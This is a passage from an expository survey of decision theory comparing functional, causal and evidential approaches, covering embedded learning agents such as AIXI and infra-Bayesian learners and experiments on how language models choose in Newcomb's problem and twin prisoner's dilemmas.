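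An agent's designer could also get many of FDT's benefits by changing what the agent wants. Suppose each dollar Emmy's twin receives is worth c dollars to Emmy. Cooperating costs Emmy $1,000 and gives her twin an extra $1,000,000, whatever her twin does, so CDT recommends it when c is above 0.001. A victim with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer. Schwarz would therefore build an agent that follows CDT and cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise.

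The two sides are answering different questions. One is about which decision theory to teach people or build into agents, and the other is about what someone already standing in front of the boxes should do. Yudkowsky and Soares give an engineer a good reason to build agents that follow FDT, if those agents will often meet accurate predictors. To persuade someone who already has the blackmailer's letter, they need a further principle, that it is rational to act as you would have committed yourself to act in advance. They defend it by arguing that a correct theory should justify its own continued use, whereas CDT justifies switching to another way of making future decisions. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that consequence and see nothing wrong with it.

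### Supposing the impossible

FDT also has the same problem as the program choosing between $5 and $10. If Emmy's decision procedure is a fixed mathematical function that outputs one-boxing, it is logically impossible for it to output two-boxing, but she has to suppose that it does to work out what would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of such suppositions.

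Schwarz raises three difficulties:

- Since anything at all follows from a contradiction, Emmy can conclude that if her procedure output two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and also that it would hold a million dollars.
- She will presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts it, so her probabilities will no longer be consistent.
- It is unclear how much else to change. If she supposes that FDT gives a different output in one problem, does it still give its usual output in a slightly different one?

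Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people manage such reasoning in practice. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial must be impossible. But these mathematicians don't know which one is impossible, and they want to find out what else would be true, whereas Emmy needs to know what *depends* on her procedure's output. Learning what else would be true is not enough for that, because EDT relies on it and goes wrong in the termite letter case.

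Kocurek supports CDT, but in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* he offers FDT a way to avoid reasoning about impossibilities. The phrase "my decision procedure" can mean the particular function Emmy actually uses, or whichever function she uses in the situation she is imagining. Only the first meaning leads to impossibilities. Under the second, "if my decision procedure had output two-boxing" describes a possible world in which she decides differently. The second meaning suits most people better, because they don't know exactly what procedure they use. Kocurek thinks it still leads to one-boxing.

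The solution does not cover matching procedures that arose independently. If the Predictor examined Emmy, it would have seen something different had she always decided differently. But if her twin is an alien who came to reason the same way by chance, the alien's procedure would be the same even if Emmy's were different. She would then have no reason to cooperate, so FDT would no longer support cooperation when only logic connects the two choices.

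An artificial agent that can read its own source code may also be certain which function it uses. Kocurek suggests that such agents could treat an impossible supposition as a change in what their words mean, which would keep their probabilities consistent. They might also learn from experience which suppositions lead to good results. He thinks the problem is solvable but the best solution is still unclear.

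### How similar must the model be?

A Predictor seldom has an exact copy of anyone. Demski and Garrabrant consider the idea that an agent has complete "logical control" over exact copies of itself, and that this control falls off sharply as other systems become less similar to it. They ask how this would work but have no answer. *Cheating Death in Damascus* says that a full statement of FDT will need a measure of similarity between algorithms.

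The gap matters most with crude Predictors, the kind that could exist. Neal's Predictor has no model of Emmy's reasoning, only figures for categories of people, gathered by watching people choose. If many of those people reason as Emmy does, her way of deciding helped to produce the figures. The Predictor may then differ from the lesion, and FDT may not recommend taking both boxes.

Suppose the chance of a one-boxing forecast would be higher by d if her procedure output one-boxing. FDT then recommends one-boxing if d is above 0.001, the same threshold as in Sjölander's comparison of EDT and CDT. But nobody knows how to measure d, because doing so requires deciding which of those people count as using her procedure. Someone who reads the same books as Emmy and reaches the same conclusion might count, while someone who one-boxes because a friend did might not. Until FDT has a rule for this,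 it makes no definite recommendation in the only version of Newcomb's problem that we could stage with present technology.

Counting other people's decisions can also lead to strange advice. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be alive and miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children. An online critic objected that the man's father, grandfather and so on would all have had to reason the same way, and that the story becomes contradictory if you follow it back to the first of them. Schwarz replied that he had in mind a father whose choice was only likely to match his son's, which avoids the contradiction.

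### Control without FDT

The central idea of FDT doesn't depend on functions or impossible suppositions. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), Leslie imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a giant mirror. He reaches out and touches flesh. The universe is perfectly symmetrical and deterministic, and he has met his double. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, his double does the same. He doesn't cause the second death, but he can ensure it by throwing his own stone. Leslie calls this *quasi-causation*.

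Leslie thinks that quasi-causation is as good as causation for bringing about results, and that it can run backwards in time. If the Predictor has a model of him that runs faster than he does, by taking one box he quasi-causes the model to have taken one box already. The model's choice then causes the million to be there by ordinary causation.

He also tries to show what is wrong with the dominance argument. Suppose that you and an actor each press one of two buttons, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the actor copies whatever you do, with a few mistakes. A table of the four possible results would still show that defecting gives you a better result whichever button the actor presses. But anyone who followed this reasoning would nearly always do badly. Causal decision theorists agree that the reasoning fails here, because your act influences the actor's. The example shows that a table of results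 can't justify defecting by itself, but it doesn't show that quasi-causation deserves the same weight as causation.

For Leslie, quasi-causation comes in degrees. He would one-box even if the Predictor were right only 60% of the time. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting adds one minute of freedom to a possible million, he thinks a probability of only 0.5000005 that the other prisoner's choice will match yours is enough to justify cooperating. He also applies the idea to elections, where by voting you may quasi-cause many like-minded people to vote, but also some supporters of the other party who resemble you in other ways.

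These thresholds are the same as EDT's, but Leslie holds that you can quasi-cause only the behaviour that results from something you share with another person, not the shared thing itself. If a gene causes both smoking and a disease, smoking doesn't quasi-cause your identical twin to have the gene or the disease. So he agrees with FDT about both smoking and Newcomb's problem, without needing logical causation. But he still has to say when a forecast is like a double's behaviour and when it is only a sign of a shared cause, and Neal's Predictor falls between the two.

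Some critics of CDT go further and say that a person can "control" the past, though not change it. If two identical programs receive identical inputs in distant rooms, each can control what the other writes on its whiteboard by choosing what to write on its own. If one of them ran yesterday, whatever today's program writes will still match what yesterday's wrote. Determinism makes the future as fixed as the past, so a compatibilist who thinks people can decide the future has little reason to find control of the past more puzzling.

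This argument is convincing for perfect copies, which can't choose differently from each other. It weakens as the copies become less alike. It doesn't establish FDT, because EDT also tells perfect copies to cooperate.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT against the charge of magical thinking in a similar way. In a deterministic world, an agent can perform only one act, yet to use CDT she must imagine performing others. They argue that anyone who says she can't control the output of her decision procedure should also say she can't control her act. The comparison is fair for a compatibilist, but it isn't exact. An act that never happens may be possible under a different past, but a function with a different output would be a different function.

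### Does being embedded favour FDT?

FDT grew out of questions about embedded agents, and it takes into account that the world may contain copies and models of the agent. Causal and evidential decision theory can accept this too. A causal decision theorist treats the Predictor's model as something Emmy can't now influence, and an evidential decision theorist treats it as something her choice gives her evidence about. Under FDT, it is partly up to her. The physical facts don't settle which view is right, just as they don't in Demski and Garrabrant's example of the two identical robots.

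FDT also treats Emmy as partly outside the causal order. The graph version of CDT cuts her act off from its earlier causes, and FDT makes the same kind of cut further back, between her decision procedure's output and whatever produced it. Without this cut, FDT would give the wrong advice about the termite letter. EDT makes no cut, so it comes closest to treating her choice as one more event in the world, but it recommends paying. If being part of the world were a reason never to imagine an agent's choice apart from its causes, that would be an objection to FDT as well as to this version of CDT.

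FDT is also hard for an embedded agent to apply. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has an accurate graph of what depends on the output of her procedure, and they say nobody yet knows how to derive such a graph from observation and experiment. Alexei could look up which characters in his video game run the same code, but Emmy would have to find her own decision procedure among the brains and machines around her, without any label in their physical description to identify it.

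## How do learning agents that model themselves behave when they are predicted?

An agent that follows FDT needs to know what depends on its decision procedure before it can choose, whereas a learning agent has to find out from experience how the world responds to it. If the world contains copies or predictors of the learning agent, the agent also has to learn about itself. Researchers have proved theorems about ideal learners in this position and run experiments on simpler ones, including language models.

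### Why AIXI cannot represent itself

AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent, considers every environment that a computer program could produce. It first gives each one a weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so simpler environments get more weight. After each observation, it raises the weights of the environments that predicted the observation well. It then takes the action with the highest expected total future reward, averaged across all the environments by weight.

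This works well if the true environment is on AIXI's list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent that gives the true environment any positive weight at the start will eventually predict correctly, even if the environment keeps changing. Game theorists call the requirement of a positive starting weight the *grain of truth*.

But no program can compute AIXI, so an environment that contains a second AIXI isn't among those AIXI considers. An AIXI that plays against a copy of itself, or faces a Predictor that contains one, therefore has no guarantee of ever predicting well.

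Adding the missing agent to the list doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two agents are each missing from the other's list. Adding the first agent to the second's list changes the second's beliefs and may change how it acts. Adding the old version of the second agent to the first's list then no longer helps, and adding the new version may change the first agent in turn.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and others found an early fix, the *reflective oracle*. This imaginary device answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program can consult the same device. A program could use the oracle to check whether its own output is more likely than not to be 1, then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly one half, so the program outputs 1 half the time. AIXI agents with this oracle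 can have each other on their lists, but each still treats its own actions as coming from outside the world it is learning about.

### Predicting your own actions

Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with *universes*. A universe, λ, specifies how the agent itself acts as well as how everything else responds. Write h for the history so far, a for the agent's next action and e for what it observes afterwards, including its reward. The agent's overall prediction, ρ, is an average over universes, each with weight w:

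w(λ given h and a) = w(λ given h) × λ(a given h) ÷ ρ(a given h)

ρ(e given h and a) = sum over every λ of w(λ given h and a) × λ(e given h and a)

The first line differs from AIXI, which changes its weights only when it observes something. This agent also changes them when it acts, because its action is evidence about which universe it is in.

With the numbers from the example of Emmy's disposition, this gives the same result as conditioning on the act. Suppose the agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, it one-boxes 95% of the time and the million is there 95% of the time. In the other, both figures are 5%. If it one-boxes, the probability it gives the first universe rises to 0.95, and the chance that the million is there rises to 0.905. An agent that kept its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world would leave that chance at 0.5.

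The agent then follows the policy with the highest expected reward according to ρ, which Meulemans and colleagues call an *embedded best response*. This is EDT. They chose it because it allows similar agents to cooperate, and because language models also estimate conditional probabilities. They point out that the agent would follow CDT, and so take both boxes, if, while planning, it changed its weights only in response to observations.

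An agent can model itself in full as part of the universe and still take both boxes. It can use its self-model to work out what its action would be evidence of, but its designer has to decide whether it should act on that evidence. An agent that does act on it also follows EDT's less popular advice. It would pay when it received the termite letter, and it would take both boxes if it could see the million.

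Meulemans and colleagues measure how closely a universe links the agent's policy, π, to the rest of the world, ν, by

log(w(λ) ÷ (w(π) × w(ν)))

In the example, each universe, each policy and each environment has a weight of 1/2. The ratio of a universe's weight to the product of its policy's and environment's weights is 2, which is one bit of shared information. If the shared information is zero for every universe, the agent behaves like one that treats itself as separate from the world.

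They also argue that a link of this kind needs no special assumption. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the description can use the same program twice. An agent that favours simple universes will therefore initially expect some other agents to resemble it. They prove that a prior of AIXI's type, extended to universes, always contains some link between the agent and its surroundings. They also prove that there is a predictor, the *reflective universal inductor*, whose list of possible universes includes some containing agents that use that same predictor.

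### How an agent learns that it faces a copy

An agent may meet a copy of itself without knowing it. Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that care only about the current round, so neither has a reason to build a reputation. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

Let c be the agent's initial probability that the other player is an exact copy. Otherwise, it thinks the other player is unrelated. Let m be the chance that an unrelated player would have defected in every round so far. After several rounds in which both have defected, the probability of a copy is

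c ÷ (c + (1 − c) × m)

If the other player is a copy, cooperating gains the agent a point, because both will do the same. If it is unrelated, cooperating costs a point whatever the other player does. The agent therefore cooperates once a copy is more likely than not. With c = 0.2 and some invented values of m, this happens after three rounds:

| Rounds in which both have defected | Chance that an unrelated player would have done the same | Probability that the other is a copy |
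|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

Both agents start cooperating in the fourth round and never stop. But if c is too low, they defect forever, even though they are copies. Suppose an unrelated player has a 15% chance of always defecting. Then m never falls below 0.15, and the agents will eventually cooperate only if c is above 0.15 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.13. Two agents with the same decision theory and evidence can therefore end up cooperating or defecting depending on what they believed at the start.

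### Beliefs that experience never tests

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing her own policy while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues define a *subjective embedded equilibrium* by two other conditions:

- each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs;
- those beliefs give the right probabilities for everything that actually happens.

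Mutual cooperation between twins meets both conditions if each believes that if it defected, the other would too. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games where every agent sees all the moves, agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. If the agents also share the same initial beliefs, their behaviour approaches an *embedded equilibrium*, in which they agree about what would follow from actions that nobody takes.

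The second condition is weak because it doesn't test what an agent believes about actions it never takes. The agent needs beliefs about those actions too, but ρ(e given h and a) is undefined if a has probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the agent to give every action a positive probability, for example by including one universe in which everything happens at random. This prevents the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem, but it doesn't make the resulting beliefs sensible.

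Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents can't see everything and don't know the rewards in advance, *any* set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent might take both boxes every day because it is convinced that one-boxing would leave it with nothing. It expects $1,000 and finds $1,000, so it never tries one-boxing and never discovers its mistake. The program that took the $5 because of a spurious proof was stuck in the same way, since its false belief kept it from taking the action that would have corrected it. We therefore can't conclude from the equilibrium concept alone that learning agents will one-box.

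An observer also can't infer an agent's decision theory from its cooperation alone. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that treats itself as separate from the world but suspects that its own move *causes* the other player to make the same one. It starts cooperating with its twin under the same condition as the embedded agent, except that c is now the probability it assigns to this false causal hypothesis.

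### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, assumes instead that the agent's hypotheses contain no grain of truth, because an agent inside the world is too small to hold an exact description of it. Its hypotheses should therefore be allowed to leave parts of the world unspecified. The agent has *Knightian uncertainty* about those parts, meaning that it has no basis for assigning probabilities. It judges each policy by the worst result that its hypotheses allow and picks the policy whose worst result is best.

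Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this type for simple problems. Each of its hypotheses contains one or more evaluators, and each evaluator values a reward function f by

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b

Here μ is an ordinary probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is a fixed amount. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds their value to b instead of discarding it. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start, which is also the aim of updateless decision theory.

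In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing. A Predictor with accuracy R reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability p × (2R − 1) + (1 − R). The average reward is then

10 × (p × (2R − 1) + 1 − R) + (1 − p)

The agent's expected reward rises with its probability of one-boxing, p, when the predictor's accuracy, R, is above 0.55, and falls with p when R is below 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2. Over 1,000 simulated plays at each accuracy, the agent consistently chose the better policy and earned the corresponding reward.

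Aryal and colleagues present this as outperforming classical decision theories, but they report no runs of Newcomb's problem by agents following CDT or EDT. They acknowledge that EDT also one-boxes here, so it would earn just as much, but they object that it misrepresents the causal structure. Their agent also had nothing to learn, because they gave it the payoffs and the Predictor's accuracy. It therefore had no worst case to guard against and only had to find the policy with the highest average reward.

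The program also passes the agent's policy to the simulated Predictor, so choosing a policy causes the forecast, and CDT would recommend one-boxing too. We can therefore infer little from the result about someone who starts choosing after the boxes are full.

The agents that Aryal and colleagues did compare were playing a different game, with no Predictor. Each agent repeatedly chose between two levers, one of which paid out more often. In a "risky" world, the better lever sometimes also cost 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents started with a definite probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent left this open. *Regret* is how far an agent's expected reward fell short of the best possible for someone who knew which world it was:

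| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution helped when the Bayesian agent was badly wrong about the danger, but it lost about 39 points when the world was nearly always safe. Caution is therefore useful to an agent that can't trust its own model, though it doesn't support either side in Newcomb's problem.

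### Learning from one act at a time

Most reinforcement learners estimate how much reward each *action* brings and take the better action more often, rather than comparing whole policies. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and co-authors that, when the environment responds to their policy, such learners can settle only on ratifiable policies and may never reach the best policy. A policy is ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to abandon it.

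The $10 game shows why. Suppose the Predictor is 90% accurate and reads the learner's current probability of one-boxing, but can't foresee which action the learner will take in a particular round:

| Probability of one-boxing | Average reward when it one-boxes | Average reward when it takes both | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $8.20 | $9.20 | $8.30 |
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $6.00 | $5.50 |
| 0.1 | $1.80 | $2.80 | $2.70 |

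In every row, two-boxing earns a dollar more than one-boxing, so the learner two-boxes more and more often. The Predictor responds by filling the box less often, and the learner's income falls until it always takes both boxes and averages $2. Choosing actions partly at random has made the learner measure the quantity that CDT uses, as forced exploration does.

A two-boxer could say that the learner has discovered the truth about its actions, and a one-boxer could point out that its income is shrinking. Both would be right. The experiment shows which behaviour this training method reinforces. A method that adjusted the policy according to its overall average payoff would push the same learner towards one-boxing.

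### What language models say and do

Language models have mostly one-boxed. According to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found in December 2024 that more capable models were more likely to one-box, and every model in an informal test in June 2025 did so. The post repeated the test with models from early 2026 and reported that every major model one-boxed, chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and gave the thirder answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. FDT recommends one-boxing and smoking, although EDT also permits smoking if the tickle defence applies. When researchers asked two later models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which decision theory they preferred, each chose FDT all 100 times.

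Such answers are weak evidence about how a model would choose, since its training data includes many arguments for one-boxing. Oesterheld's benchmark, DTBench, is meant to separate skill from opinion. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes.

The attitude questions are also flawed. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses one about whether an AI assistant *must* warn a programmer after noticing that a program will learn to behave as CDT recommends. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as a CDT answer, although someone who rejects CDT could also say no.

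Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested choices instead of opinions. They put nine models in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the one between identical agents, and told each that the other player's decision-making was 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% similar to its own. They took ten samples at each level:

| Model | Response to the similarity score |
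|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of samples, but not at all at the highest levels |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both actions at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

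When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Even at 100% similarity, GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason as CDT recommends in its written reasoning, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence.

When models cooperated, they often used the score in an expected-value calculation. Most assumed that the other player would copy their choice with probability s, where s is the score, and would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2 × s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 0.5. In a few cases the model assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice. Cooperating is still worth 2 × s, but defecting is worth s + 3 × (1 − s), so cooperating is better only when s is above 0.75.

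The models also responded sensibly to higher stakes. When Kundu and colleagues gave each player three extra points if the other cooperated, the first threshold fell to 0.2. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated, starting at much lower scores than before.

The models' behavior resembles EDT but doesn't fully match it. EDT recommends cooperating only if the score is evidence of what the other player will do, and several models cooperated when it wasn't. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated this score as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models also cooperated less when the instructions described differences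 between the players instead of similarities.

These models seem to have learned to treat the word "similar" as a reason to cooperate, without reliably checking what the similarity consists of. Their behaviour therefore doesn't show that intelligent agents converge on EDT.

### Training a model to prefer CDT

A model's preference between decision theories can also change with training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In one, two stallholders at a fair must each decide whether to hold the standard price (cooperate) or slash it (defect). Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

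The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt and graded each response by its average score against the other 15. They reinforced responses that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below it. Suppose 12 of the 16 cooperate. Each cooperator meets 11 other cooperators and four defectors, and averages (11 − 4) ÷ 15, or 0.47. Each defector meets 12 cooperators and three other defectors, and averages 24 ÷ 15, or 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes defection more likely.

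The same thing happens in any mixed group. Yet a model that always cooperates scores 1 against its copy, while one that always defects scores 0. The method pushes the model towards defecting because it grades each response with the other 15 held fixed, as a causal decision theorist would. Someone who accepts causal decision theory will think the model learned the right behavior, but others can reply that the researchers built that result into the grading.

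The training also changed Kimi's answers to questions outside the game. After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The researchers think it very unlikely that companies will train their models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. They expect any similar pressure in more general multi-agent training to be weaker and less consistent, although there may be far more of that training.

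Kimi's new view was not very stable. The researchers asked it 20 times whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational. It never said yes before training, and said yes 18 times afterwards. But when they asked whether Less Wrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it never said yes before or after training. Its written reasoning suggests that the mention of Less Wrong led it to return to the view that cooperation is rational.
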